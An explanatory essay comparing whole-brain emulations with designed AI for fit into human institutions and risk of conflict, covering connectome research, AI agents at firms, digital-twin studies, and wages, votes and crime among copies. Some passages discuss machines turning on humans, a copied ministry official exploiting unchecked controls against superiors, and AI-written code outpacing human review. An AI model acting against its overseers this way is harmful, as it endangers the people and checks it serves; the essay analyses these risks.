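# Emulated minds and de novo AI: which would fit human institutions better, and which would bring less conflict

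## The two claims and the machines they compare

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a copy of a person's brain as software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a computer model that responds to the world as that person would. Nobody has yet done this for a human, or even for a mouse. Economists and philosophers have still argued about what a society containing such copies would look like, often comparing them with artificial intelligence that engineers design or train from scratch. Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan, two economists at George Mason University, have made claims that favor opposite sides of that comparison.

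Hanson (2016) made the claim about fit in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, writing that emulations, or "ems", "can fit much more directly and easily into the various social slots" of the human society that precedes them. These slots are positions, such as jobs, offices and legal roles, that a machine could take over from a human. Hanson therefore expected less sudden change in cities, firms and professions if emulations replaced people than if designed machines did.

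Caplan's claim is about danger. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016), a response to Hanson's book, he held that so long as machines are psychologically robot-like, "biological humans will remain in charge of politics and business". If they are psychologically human-like, he expected them to "probably do terrible things to the first generation of biological humans" they meet.

Hanson sorts machines by whether their minds were copied from people or engineered, while Caplan sorts them by psychology. Caplan expects only a modest practical gap between emulations and other AI, since whoever chooses people to copy would choose robot-like ones. A designed machine could also turn out to have human-like motives. Together, the two economists' claims suggest an awkward trade-off, in which the likeness that helps a machine fit into human institutions also makes it a threat to the humans there. But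 showing that emulations fit in well doesn't establish the danger Caplan describes unless it also shows that they keep the parts of human psychology that worry him.

### Emulations and de novo AI

In Hanson's account, an emulation starts from one particular human brain. A scan records the features and connections of the brain's cells, and a computer model processes signals according to them. If the model is good enough, its overall pattern of inputs and outputs is very close to the original person's. People could talk with it and persuade it to take a job. It would remember a past, feel hopeful or ashamed, and have friends and bosses.

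Emulating a mind requires three technologies. Scanning records how the brain's cells are connected. Cell models describe how each kind of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Computers must be fast and large enough to simulate billions of these cells together. Engineers could in principle copy a mind without understanding it. According to *Whole brain emulation*, a profile from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, the likely constraint is the capacity to scan and simulate brains, more than any theory of how they work.

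*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory work in roughly this order. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. After the animal dies, they fix its brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a wiring diagram that shows which neurons connect to which. Modellers then assign equations to the neurons and adjust the numbers in those equations until the model's activity matches the recordings. The scan destroys the brain, so researchers cannot go back to measure anything important they missed.

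Zanichelli and colleagues also separate emulation from simulation. Both match a system's outputs, but an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, while a simulation can use any means. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters to an employer or a court because a convincing imitation of a trusted person may not behave as that person would in a situation the diary never covered.

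De novo AI is a machine mind that engineers design or train, without copying it from one person's brain. Hanson calls such machines "traditional robots", though most would be software with no body. Today's large language models count as de novo AI even though they learn from human writing. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without copying the feathers and muscles of birds.

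Hanson's definition leaves out a case between the two. Schons expects the first human brain models to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough of it. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes such a mind in a thought experiment. A company assembles "Emma" from the scans of thousands of volunteers, then adjusts her over what she experiences as millions of years until she thinks coherently. Emma has a human-like brain, but she has no earlier human life and so no former job to return to. Her makers also shaped her motives much as engineers shape those of a trained AI. Here, "emulation" means a copy of a particular person, as Hanson intends, though the early products of the technology may well be more like Emma.

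### Integration and conflict

Integration means that machines work, own property, make contracts and submit to government under institutions made for humans. Conflict means violence, expropriation or forced subjection. The two can vary independently, but people debating the question often shift from one to the other.

Suppose a finance ministry employs an emulation of its most experienced official. She knows the procedures and her colleagues already trust her, so she fits in almost ideally and the ministry has to change very little. She also knows which signatures release money and which checks nobody performs. If she and several hundred copies of her came to want something that their human superiors refused, that knowledge would make them far more dangerous than a machine unfamiliar with the ministry. A machine that fits in badly might force the ministry to rewrite all its procedures but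 never harm anyone.

Conflict could arise between humans and machines, among humans, or among machines. Caplan warns of the first, with emulations turning on the humans who own most of the wealth. Humans may also fight one another over machines, for instance over who owns them or who loses wages to them, even if every machine is perfectly obedient. Hanson worries more about conflict among machines than his remarks on social slots might suggest. He thinks the main risk to humans and to nature over the longer run is probably war or revolution within the emulations' civilisation. He also sees a reasonable hope that emulations would leave humans in peace, much as people today rarely kill retirees and take their possessions.

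He and Caplan could therefore both be right about fit and still disagree about whom to fear. For the same reason, evidence that one of these relations would be peaceful is weak evidence that another would be. Emulations might feel strong loyalty to their human relatives and still wreck the world those relatives live in while fighting among themselves.

### The two technologies in late 2026

Hanson thought that the computing, scanning and cell modelling needed for emulation would all be ready within roughly a century. For traditional robots able to do almost all jobs, he preferred an estimate of two to four centuries. He had worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, and when he met other experienced researchers he asked how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years. They typically answered that it had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability, with no noticeable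 acceleration. Hanson extrapolated from these answers that the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Researchers asked directly for a date tended to say thirty or forty years, but he trusted them more about their own subfield's recent past than about the whole field's future.

The half of the timetable that concerns emulation has held up reasonably well. Laboratories have complete wiring diagrams for a few very small animals. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues count around ten connectomes of it. A 2024 map of an adult female fruit fly's brain covers 139,255 neurons. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) reports that it contains over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections. In mammals, researchers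 have made dense reconstructions of only small pieces of brain. The largest from a mouse is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. The largest from a human is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

A wiring diagram alone is not enough to run a brain, and some public claims have gone further than the science. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and showed a virtual insect that walks, grooms and feeds. The company plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Its brain model is based on one that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. In that model, only the layout and the number of contacts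 come from the measured map, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Another model predicts the chemical type of each synapse, the junction between two neurons, and every neuron gets the same firing threshold and time constants because nobody can measure them cell by cell. Shiu's model still passed some tests. It predicted which neurons would make a fly extend its proboscis, and experiments on live flies confirmed some of its predictions.

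The male fly map prompted a second wave of demonstrations in September, in which virtual flies played *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The *Beat Saber* player, for example, had learned one track and could not play others.

Learning is the main thing these models lack. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo written with the help of a language model and posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that most demonstrations hold the strengths of connections fixed. A human emulation built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. It would be unsuitable for nearly every role Hanson has in mind, since even a routine job requires remembering that morning's instructions.

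Forecasts put a human emulation decades away, with wide uncertainty. Schons expects a well-validated fly or fish model in three to eight years, a first convincing mouse in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) also gives "a few decades", but this estimate is hardly independent, since one of the institute's researchers co-wrote the 2025 report with Schons. A more sceptical neuroscientist, Forrest Collman, told The New York Times (2025) that mapping a human brain still felt out of reach. Even if Schons's human date slipped by 50 years, it would fall within Hanson's century. The machines would be expensive at first. The LessWrong memo estimates that one real-time emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's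 H100 chips or their equivalent. A language model wrote most of the appendix that contains the detailed accounting, but Schons separately estimates that even a simple model would need about 20,000 processors.

The timetable's forecast of slow progress in de novo AI has fared badly. People still do most paid work, so AI has not reached Hanson's threshold of doing almost all jobs. But a field that covers 5 to 10 per cent of the distance in twenty years should not, a decade later, be producing general-purpose systems that do parts of expert work. Brain emulation research itself now uses AI for such work. On their report's website, Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that they used language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to search the literature, draft sections and extract data from papers, and that they checked the results. PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing system from Google, cuts human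 proofreading by a factor of about 80, on Schons's figures. Bradley and Saad describe progress toward general AI as impressive and progress toward detailed emulation as modest, and say such emulations may not be feasible for decades, if ever. The LessWrong memo gives one person's guess that AI will match humans across the board within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. De novo AI could still arrive first even if that guess is wrong by a wide margin.

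The assumption that emulations come first has therefore lost its support, which weakens Hanson's argument. He pictured emulations arriving while there was still "plenty of demand for human workers", so that they could take jobs that humans held. If de novo AI arrives first, it may already have filled those jobs, or reorganised them around machines that are nothing like people. This doesn't undermine the narrower claim that a human-like mind suits a position designed for humans better than an alien one does, but it is now unclear whether many such positions will be left.

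The comparison still matters, partly because advanced AI could bring emulation forward. The memo's author thinks that if human-level AI existed tomorrow, a human emulation would take at least six months on very optimistic assumptions, and more realistically over a year, because chemical processes limit how fast tissue can be prepared and imaged. Emulations might then follow de novo AI closely and have to share a society with it. More importantly, neither economist's claim depends on when emulations arrive. Each argues that some feature of a machine makes it easy to absorb or likely to fight, and several of these features are not unique to emulations. Bradley and Saad observe that near-term AI and emulations would both be easy to copy and a source of cheap labour. If copying strains human institutions, a society that never builds an emulation will still face that strain. If the trouble comes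 from human motives instead, how much of it a trained machine causes will depend on how far it acquires them.

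## How copies of people could take over existing jobs and offices

Hanson's remark about social slots comes from an essay on what people alive today can do to affect a distant future in which machines do most of the work. Much of his answer is discouraging, because most changes don't last. If someone opens one more sandwich shop in a city, another may soon close, leaving the city with as many as before. The ways people coordinate with one another, such as speaking the same language and living under the same laws, are among the things that last longest, because they are so hard to change. Whether today's efforts to improve a court or a profession will still matter in a machine society therefore depends on whether the machines keep such arrangements or replace them.

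He argues that emulations would mostly leave existing jobs unchanged at first. Because an emulation can learn, negotiate and take orders as a person does, employers could give it an existing job without redesigning the work. If jobs stay as they are, firms, professions, cities and nations have less reason to reorganise. People who invest in those institutions now can then expect their investment to last into the era of emulations.

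Hanson's *Can Human-Like Software Win?* gives a more general reason to expect this. The productivity of any software depends partly on what people have built to match it. Familiar programs benefit from decades of work fitting them to computer hardware, and the software in human brains benefits in a similar way from its fit with language, firms, law and government. An emulation would keep that fit and also run on computers.

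The argument is strongest for single jobs and weaker for cities and labour markets. In his own chapter, Hanson predicts that emulations would crowd into a few tall cities packed with hot computer hardware, do most of their work in virtual reality and sell their labour in markets that a few main suppliers dominate. Those are large changes, even if every job description survives. They follow from the ease of copying emulations and from the hardware they need, whereas the argument about slots rests on their psychology. Hanson claims only that there is less reason to expect big immediate changes, and that claim depends heavily on the word "immediate".

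He also argues that once emulations run the economy, engineers would look for ways to modify emulated brains, mainly to make workers more productive in existing jobs and relationships. Most changes would be small, so minds and institutions would change together. With practice, engineers would learn to separate useful parts of an emulated brain and explain how those parts work. Developers of de novo AI could then build similar parts into their own systems, and would have a commercial reason to, since such parts would fit easily into an economy of emulations. If de novo AI eventually outperformed emulations at nearly every job, it would take over from them while many human arrangements were still in place.

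This later stage depends on emulated brains staying hard to understand. A review of *The Age of Em* on the Bayesian Investor site calls this one of the least certain assumptions in Hanson's scenario. The scenario requires that emulations live through many centuries, as they experience time, before anyone builds human-level AI from scratch. It also requires that engineers find only moderate improvements to emulations, at most a doubling of IQ, before returns diminish. If an early discovery transformed emulated minds, institutions would have no time to adjust.

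Many small changes could together leave a worker not much like a person, even if its job stayed the same, a possibility Hanson does not discuss. A reader who commented on his post about human-like software expected employers to remove features as well as improve them. A help-line worker would do better without any concern for status, because it could then tolerate callers swearing at it all day, and a programmer might do better without sexual interests or a desire for glory. Hanson expects engineers to choose changes that make a worker more useful in an existing job, and each of these removals would do that.

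### A society guessed from software

Hanson cannot reason about de novo AI from human psychology, so he looks at existing software. He thinks past software is the best available guide to future software unless there is a good reason to expect a particular change. He therefore expects a society of de novo machines to resemble our largest software systems, especially those that run across many firms in many industries.

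Such systems are organised very differently from an office. In a later post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson describes brain software as highly integrated and artificial software as modular. Modules are quick to build but decay sooner. A modular society might resemble a payments network, where one component checks an account number, another converts a currency, and each passes on its result in a fixed format. No component has a career or a reputation, and engineers replace any that stops working well. If machines did most work this way, jobs and professions might disappear because the work no longer required them.

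In a 2015 funding proposal, *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, Hanson planned to better support this guess by collecting models of what it costs to write, test and adapt code, and applying them to AI close to human level. The 2016 chapter describes the general method but gives no such estimates, so it describes a de novo society in much less detail than it does emulations.

### One associate, two replacements

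Suppose a commercial law firm loses an associate (a salaried lawyer below partner) who drafts and negotiates loan agreements. The firm can replace him with an emulation of its best associate, Marta, or with a de novo system. Assume that both are legally allowed to do the job and would do the written work equally well at the same price.

The emulation needs little training. She remembers the firm's standard agreements, which partner dislikes long preambles and which bank always asks for another concession on the last day. She has to read her predecessor's files and catch up on what has happened since the scan, as any colleague would after a long absence. The partner who supervises her already knows that Marta is reliable on security documents and weak on tax, so he can read the tax clauses closely and skim the rest. He trusts Marta because he has watched her work for six years and once saw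 her report a mistake that nobody else had found. If the emulation is faithful, his experience with Marta is also evidence about the copy.

Liability takes a little more work. The firm is liable to clients for the copy's mistakes, as it would be for any associate's, and its insurer can check Marta's claims record. A regulator would have to decide whether her licence to practise covers a copy of her. Some clients may refuse to deal with software, and others may want to know which Marta they are talking to. But a client who likes her can call the copy, who remembers their last deal.

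The de novo system may have wider legal knowledge than Marta, but it has none of this history. Much of what she knows about the firm isn't in any manual, so somebody must write it down or give the system enough old files to infer it. Supervision is harder because the system's mistakes may not occur where an associate's would. It might handle the tax clauses perfectly and then cite a non-existent case in a routine paragraph that the partner would normally skim. He can read everything, which uses up much of the time saved, or the firm can design new checks. He can use the vendor's tests and his own trials to decide how far to rely on the system, but he may need to repeat the trials after every update.

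When something goes wrong, the fault could lie with the vendor, the firm's instructions or the partner who approved the draft. The firm has to agree in advance with its vendor and insurer on who bears which loss. Clients who used to call the associate will probably call the partner instead. A large client might also decide to run the same system in its own legal department, and the position would then disappear from the firm.

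Law firms use the associate's job partly to find out who should become a partner. A firm could in principle promote Marta's copy. If the firm cannot promote the de novo system but gives it all the junior work, the firm will eventually need another way to produce partners.

So the firm has to change less for the copy, as Hanson says. But most of the copy's advantage comes from being a copy of Marta. An emulation of an equally brilliant associate from a firm in another city would still make human kinds of mistakes and understand an instruction given in half a sentence, but she would not know the clients, and the partner would not know her weaknesses. A generic emulation like Emma would have no professional past. A de novo system that kept its memories and worked at the firm for six years would build up a record of its own, so some of the fit that Hanson credits to emulations comes from experience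 inside the firm.

### Keeping the posts and replacing the people

The firm could also give a de novo system the first drafts this year and routine negotiations the next, while the associate's job slowly shrinks. Hanson grants that a world of de novo machines "could in principle evolve gradually" from a human one, with machines taking over human slots. He observes that machines have displaced workers at a modest and fairly constant rate even as computers improved exponentially, and he attributes this to the fact that jobs vary enormously in how much computing power they require. He expects a larger reorganisation only if machines differ enough from people in cost or productivity to make other arrangements more efficient, which he considers plausible.

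Machines can clearly take over some tasks without the social relationships that came with them. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that bank clerks kept up social relationships and cash machines do not. Banks automated handing out money without building a machine that could chat, and let customers do without the conversation.

Emulations offer no such piecemeal route, because a partial emulation is worth very little. In his 2015 proposal, Hanson called the transition to an emulation economy "especially jerky and disruptive" for this reason, and contrasted it with ordinary AI, which is useful well before it reaches human level. He makes the same point in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, where he expects emulations to displace most humans over a short period, and even to take back jobs that people had recently lost to computers, while other software improves gradually.

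These statements are consistent with the 2016 chapter only if one separates how much an institution must change from how quickly its staff are replaced. A ministry could keep every post and procedure, and all the humans in those posts could still lose them within a few years. Hanson's argument is about whether the posts survive. For someone who holds one, de novo AI that takes over one task at a time might well be less disruptive than emulations, even if it eventually leaves the ministry unrecognisable.

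### AI agents in offices designed for people

Some employers now place AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, in organisations that are still mostly human. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reports that agents at the American bank BNY have logins, email addresses, human managers and performance reviews. HR Grapevine (2025) describes one that can find a flaw in computer code, write a correction and submit it to a manager for approval, much as a junior programmer would. InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) counts only 134 such agents at BNY beside roughly 48,100 human staff, or fewer than three per thousand.

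Even here, the fit is partly presentation. BNY runs each of its AI personas as several instances and confines each instance to one team so that none has broad access to the bank's information, whereas a human who changes teams takes her knowledge with her. Microsoft, which sells such technology, says in *The Making of a Frontier Firm* that each digital employee is a "super agent" built from multiple agents, which sounds closer to Hanson's modular software than to a colleague. It also says that no management textbook quite covers the job of the woman who oversees several of them. *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*, by the research firm Forrester, credits the bank's success to preparing its technical platform first, then its people, and only then automating. If that is right, BNY changed a good deal before the agents could fill positions that look unchanged. None of these accounts independently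 measures how well the agents work.

Better evidence comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before anyone adds them. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Because the whole company was changing during those months, the researchers also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same calendar month. They attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to AI on that stricter comparison. Output rose by roughly 12 per cent when a developer started using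 the tools, and most of the remaining gain came over months of further use.

The company kept both its developers and its reviewers, but the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. Reviews in which a human wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent, and by the end of the period the company was approving some changes automatically. The partner in the law firm would face the same problem if his new associate produced twice as many drafts.

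He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, since developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, but that measure would miss slower damage. The gain was 44 per cent in newer collections of code, but about 12 per cent, and statistically indistinguishable from zero, in those dating from before 2022. This may be because AI fits worst where an organisation has accumulated the most history, but the newer code also used more modern technology, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. The researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools.

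Volunteer projects may not reorganise at all. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source software and found that most pull requests (proposed changes) that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Even contributors with little standing in a project got such work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members got work written without AI. Rules for AI agents were scarce. An organisation can apparently fit a machine into an existing position by checking its work less, and the integration will then seem smooth until something goes wrong.

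The pressure on reviewers came from the volume of work, and emulated programmers who wrote twice as much would have put the same pressure on them. So although de novo AI forced a change in how people worked, that change does not by itself support Hanson. Emulations might have made the problem easier to fix, because the company could have added reviewers whose judgement its engineers already knew. Instead it had to start trusting automated reviewers that researchers are only beginning to evaluate.

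### Machines that learned from human writing

Today's language models don't fit well into Hanson's contrast between copied brains and ordinary software. They learned from human writing, so employers can give them instructions in plain English, and they have some of the compatibility with language, firms and law that Hanson thought human minds would have when competing with software.

By 2023 he had begun to treat AI this way himself. In the Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he argued that people want AIs to share their world and are therefore giving them human tendencies, including friendship, laughter, markets, law and democracy. He expected AIs to pass these on when they help to build their successors. In the 2016 chapter, human arrangements reached later machines through a long period of emulation. If training on human culture can also pass on some of those arrangements,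 de novo AI that arrives before emulations need not produce a society as foreign as the one he guessed from large software systems. However, the essay offers no evidence on how deep the tendencies go, and a model that writes well about friendship may not form the kind of friendships that offices depend on.

A language model would come closer to an emulation if it could stand in for a particular person. Researchers have tried to build such "digital twins" by giving a model information about someone and asking it to answer as that person would. J. S. Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each, and their twins reproduced participants' answers to a large American social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. But *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a review of this work, reports that models given only a person's demographics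 scored 0.74, against 0.83 for models given the interview, on a scale where 1 means matching the participants' own consistency. On economic games the twins scored only 0.66.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They made a "twin" of each person by giving a model that person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. They then asked 1,784 of the same people and their twins new questions, in 19 studies with 164 measured outcomes. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the two answers, as a fraction of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with demographics alone and 0.734 with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629.

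Accuracy of this kind can be high even if a twin captures nothing specific to its person, because most people's answers lie fairly close to the average. Peng and colleagues therefore also checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers than other twins. The correlation averaged only 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. The twins also varied less than the people they represented on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on factual questions they tended to answer everything correctly. An employer might welcome the extra knowledge, but it is another difference between the twin and the person.

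Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out what the twins miss. They treat a person's answer to a question as a sum:

answer = average answer to that question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular response to that question + noise

The general tendency is a habit such as rating everything higher than other people do. The particular response is whatever is stable about this person on this question, like a fondness for jazz combined with a dislike of cilantro. In one dataset, people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, which let Ahn and colleagues separate stable differences from noise. General tendencies accounted for 6.4 per cent of the variation around the average answer, particular responses for 54.8 per cent and noise for 38.8 per cent. The twins recovered about a tenth of the particular responses, while people's own earlier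 answers recovered 58 per cent. In all four datasets they examined, predicting the average answer for everybody was more accurate than using the twins.

More data about each person has not solved this so far, and neither have newer models. Training the model further on people's answers made the twins more varied as a group, raising their spread from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread in one dataset, but it also made them worse at matching the right answer to the right person. The records may already contain some of the missing information. A standard statistical method that used the same records predicted about twice as much of the individual variation as the twin did in one dataset, and nearly three times as much in another, though it could also learn from other people's answers to the same question. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found something similar with personality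 questionnaires. In many of its tests the models' answers stayed close to what they would predict for anyone, and even the best model, GPT-4, individualised its answers only for certain traits.

Doing a job differs from answering surveys, and a twin built from years of Marta's drafts and emails would have more relevant material than a questionnaire provides. It might reproduce her drafting style very well. The studies still suggest that the twin would tend to do what a competent associate usually does, even where Marta would not. It might approve a clause that she always refuses, or fail to report a mistake that she would have admitted. That may be good enough for a job that any competent associate could fill, and a language model could then do much of the work without anyone being copied. The case for emulations is stronger in positions that people give to a particular person, such as a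 senior partner, a judge or the official whom a minister trusts with bad news.

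## Where copying, speed and selection strain human institutions

The law firm could take on one copy of Marta without changing much. But with her scan, the firm could run ten thousand copies of her, and so could any other firm she agreed to work for. Payrolls, electoral rolls and prisons are designed on the assumption that a person has one body and one lifespan, and that raising and training another adult takes more than twenty years. An emulation can break all of these assumptions even if it thinks exactly as a human does.

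The *Introduction* to Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a world of many billions of ems, perhaps trillions, most of them copies of the thousand humans best suited to the available jobs. With a trillion ems, the average clan (all the copies descended from one scanned person) would have about a billion members. The typical em runs at roughly 1,000 times human speed, and the economy doubles about every month, or faster. The whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar.

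### Growth and speed

Copying is the main reason for the growth. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson explains that today's economy can add machines quickly but skilled workers only slowly, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. If factories can make workers as fast as they make machines, that limit disappears. He estimates the rate in two rough ways. First, factories and machine shops today take about one to three months to produce machines equivalent to their own. Second, the economy's doubling time fell from about 250,000 years among foragers to 1,000 among farmers and 15 in the industrial era, and another fall of similar proportions would bring it to weeks or months. Hanson calls predictions from this historical pattern "clearly fantastic", since they rest on a handful of data points.

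An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) says the world economy will never double even annually, because it faces too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. He may well be right, but a clan could grow large enough to swamp one profession or one city's elections long before the world economy doubled.

The speed estimate depends more directly on growth. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson guessed that a mind becomes too inflexible to work after perhaps several centuries of experience. He arrives at 1,000 times human speed because he expects an office worker's career to fit within one doubling of the economy, so that her skills stay useful throughout. At that speed, a month lasts her about 83 subjective years, and the economy seems to her to change more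 slowly than ours seems to us. If the economy doubled only every fifteen years, as it does now, the same reasoning would give five or six times human speed.

To an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, thirty days' notice would feel like 82 years, a five-year parliament like 5,000 years, and a one-minute conversation with a human like nearly seventeen hours. Caplan thinks that speed also compounds the risk of conflict. But the first emulations would probably not run so fast. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) points out that most of their co-workers would be human and most physical processes would run at a human pace, so hardware that ran them much faster might not be worth its cost. Marta's copy would keep ordinary office hours at first. Trouble would come later, once emulations dealt mainly with one another, so a smooth first few years would be poor evidence that the following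 years would go well.

Running emulations slowly causes difficulties too. Hardware costs are roughly proportional to speed, so an emulation that costs $2,000 a year at human speed would cost $2 a year at a thousandth of that speed. She would experience about nine hours a year, and $200 invested at 1 per cent would support her indefinitely. Life tenancies, life sentences and lifetime judicial appointments all rely on people dying, but she need not die unless the civilisation that runs her collapses.

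De novo AI raises most of the same problems. It already produces code faster than people can review it, as the software company found. Its owners can also run it slowly or store it for decades, although a stored language model does not hold a life tenancy.

### The contract lawyer's wage

In his 1994 argument about wages, Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and unique possessions, while the copy would start from scratch. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which requires the copy to have enough income for some minimum standard of living.

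If contract lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy doesn't even need a gift. She can borrow the price of her hardware, repay it from her wages and still prefer existing to not existing. The same reasoning applies to a second copy and a third. Each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes the wage down, until the lawyer would no longer agree to another copy.

Most uploads might refuse such offers, perhaps because they dislike the competition or find the idea repellent. This would hardly matter if a few others accepted and could not collude to keep wages high. The wage would fall to near the lowest that any capable contract lawyer would accept, and a large share of contract lawyers would be copies of whoever would work for the least. Hanson expected some delay, because most jobs involve learning from colleagues, and he thought that creative trades might suffer if too many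 workers thought alike. He suggested that standardised workers might even be an advantage in contract law, since a large clan of copies could build a reputation.

In the io9 interview he reduced this to a formula:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + margin

The margin is the extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete for the same type of job. Suppose hardware costs $2,000 a year, training one excellent contract lawyer costs $1,000,000, and each copy works for one year. If the clan makes 10,000 copies, training adds $100 to the cost of each, so the wage before the margin is $2,100. With 100 copies it would be $12,000, and with a million it would be $2,001. Running the copies faster doesn't change the result much, because a lawyer at 1,000 times human speed needs about 1,000 times the hardware and does about 1,000 times the work.

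The margin could be large while only one clan had mastered a trade. Hanson compared such a clan to a software company, which charges far more than the cost of making another copy to recover its investment. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects competition to reduce these margins. Once a thousand people have been scanned and engineers have found a thousand useful small changes to their minds, he thinks almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, or at most about $8,000 in the example.

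Minimum wages for ems would be hard to enforce. Hanson expects places that impose them to lose business to places that don't, and employers to run hidden copies. Rules about rest and dismissal would be even harder to apply. An em who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs three hours of hardware for every hour of work, whereas a copy who works for eight hours and then ends needs only one. Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs" and thinks they would do most of the work. Labour inspectors would have to decide whether ending a spur counts as the end of a shift, a dismissal or a killing.

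The formula fits de novo AI at least as well as emulations, since a developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over every copy it runs. But the 1994 argument relies on one human feature, the lawyer's ability to refuse. That puts a floor under her wage, even if a low one, and a machine that doesn't care whether its life is worth living has no such floor. Copying would therefore push down the pay of humans who compete with either kind of machine, and de novo AI might push it down further.

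### Counting votes

In a city with 100,000 human voters and one clan of 150,000 copies, giving each mind one vote would give the clan 60 per cent of the total, enough to outvote all the humans together. The clan could run its copies for election day alone, which at $2,000 a year each would cost about $820,000. Very slow copies would cost even less, and Hanson gives the differences in speed as the reason one vote per em would not work.

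The city could instead give each original person one vote and make her copies share it. The clan would then have one vote in 100,001, or about 0.001 per cent, and nobody could gain influence by copying herself. This seems reasonable on the day of copying, when the copies agree about nearly everything, but after a subjective century of separate lives they might agree about very little, and each would still have only a 150,000th of a vote.

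Hanson thinks that weighting votes by speed could work. A mind that lives through 1,000 years between elections arguably has more at stake in each one. Under this rule, 100 copies running at 1,000 times human speed would have 100,000 votes, half the total. Since running a mind faster costs more, voting power would roughly follow spending on hardware, and most people would probably object to that. Hanson also concedes that the rule would need intrusive monitoring, because officials would have to know how fast every voter was running.

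In *Ideas wanted*, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked LessWrong readers how much of democracy could or should survive in a world of copies. Hanson suggested in 1994 that large families of copies could at least find obvious candidates to represent them in a legislature. He later predicted that shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of em cities and firms, with high costs from lobbying.

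The difficulty of counting copies goes beyond elections. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether running the same conscious life N times is worth N times as much as running it once, or about the same. The case for counting the copies as one is strongest when every experience is identical, as in his thought experiment, and weakens as the lives diverge. Kent observes that similar questions will arise for any AI that people can replicate and think has moral weight. The election arithmetic also applies to de novo AI if it ever has votes.

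### Crimes and debts with a shared past

Suppose one of Marta's copies steals from a client. If the copies separated before she thought of it, the others are innocent. If they separated after the theft, they all remember committing it. They could also have planned it as one person on Sunday, separated on Monday, and then differed over whether to go through with it. Criminal law distinguishes planning from acting, but it has no rule for several people who were a single person when they made the plan.

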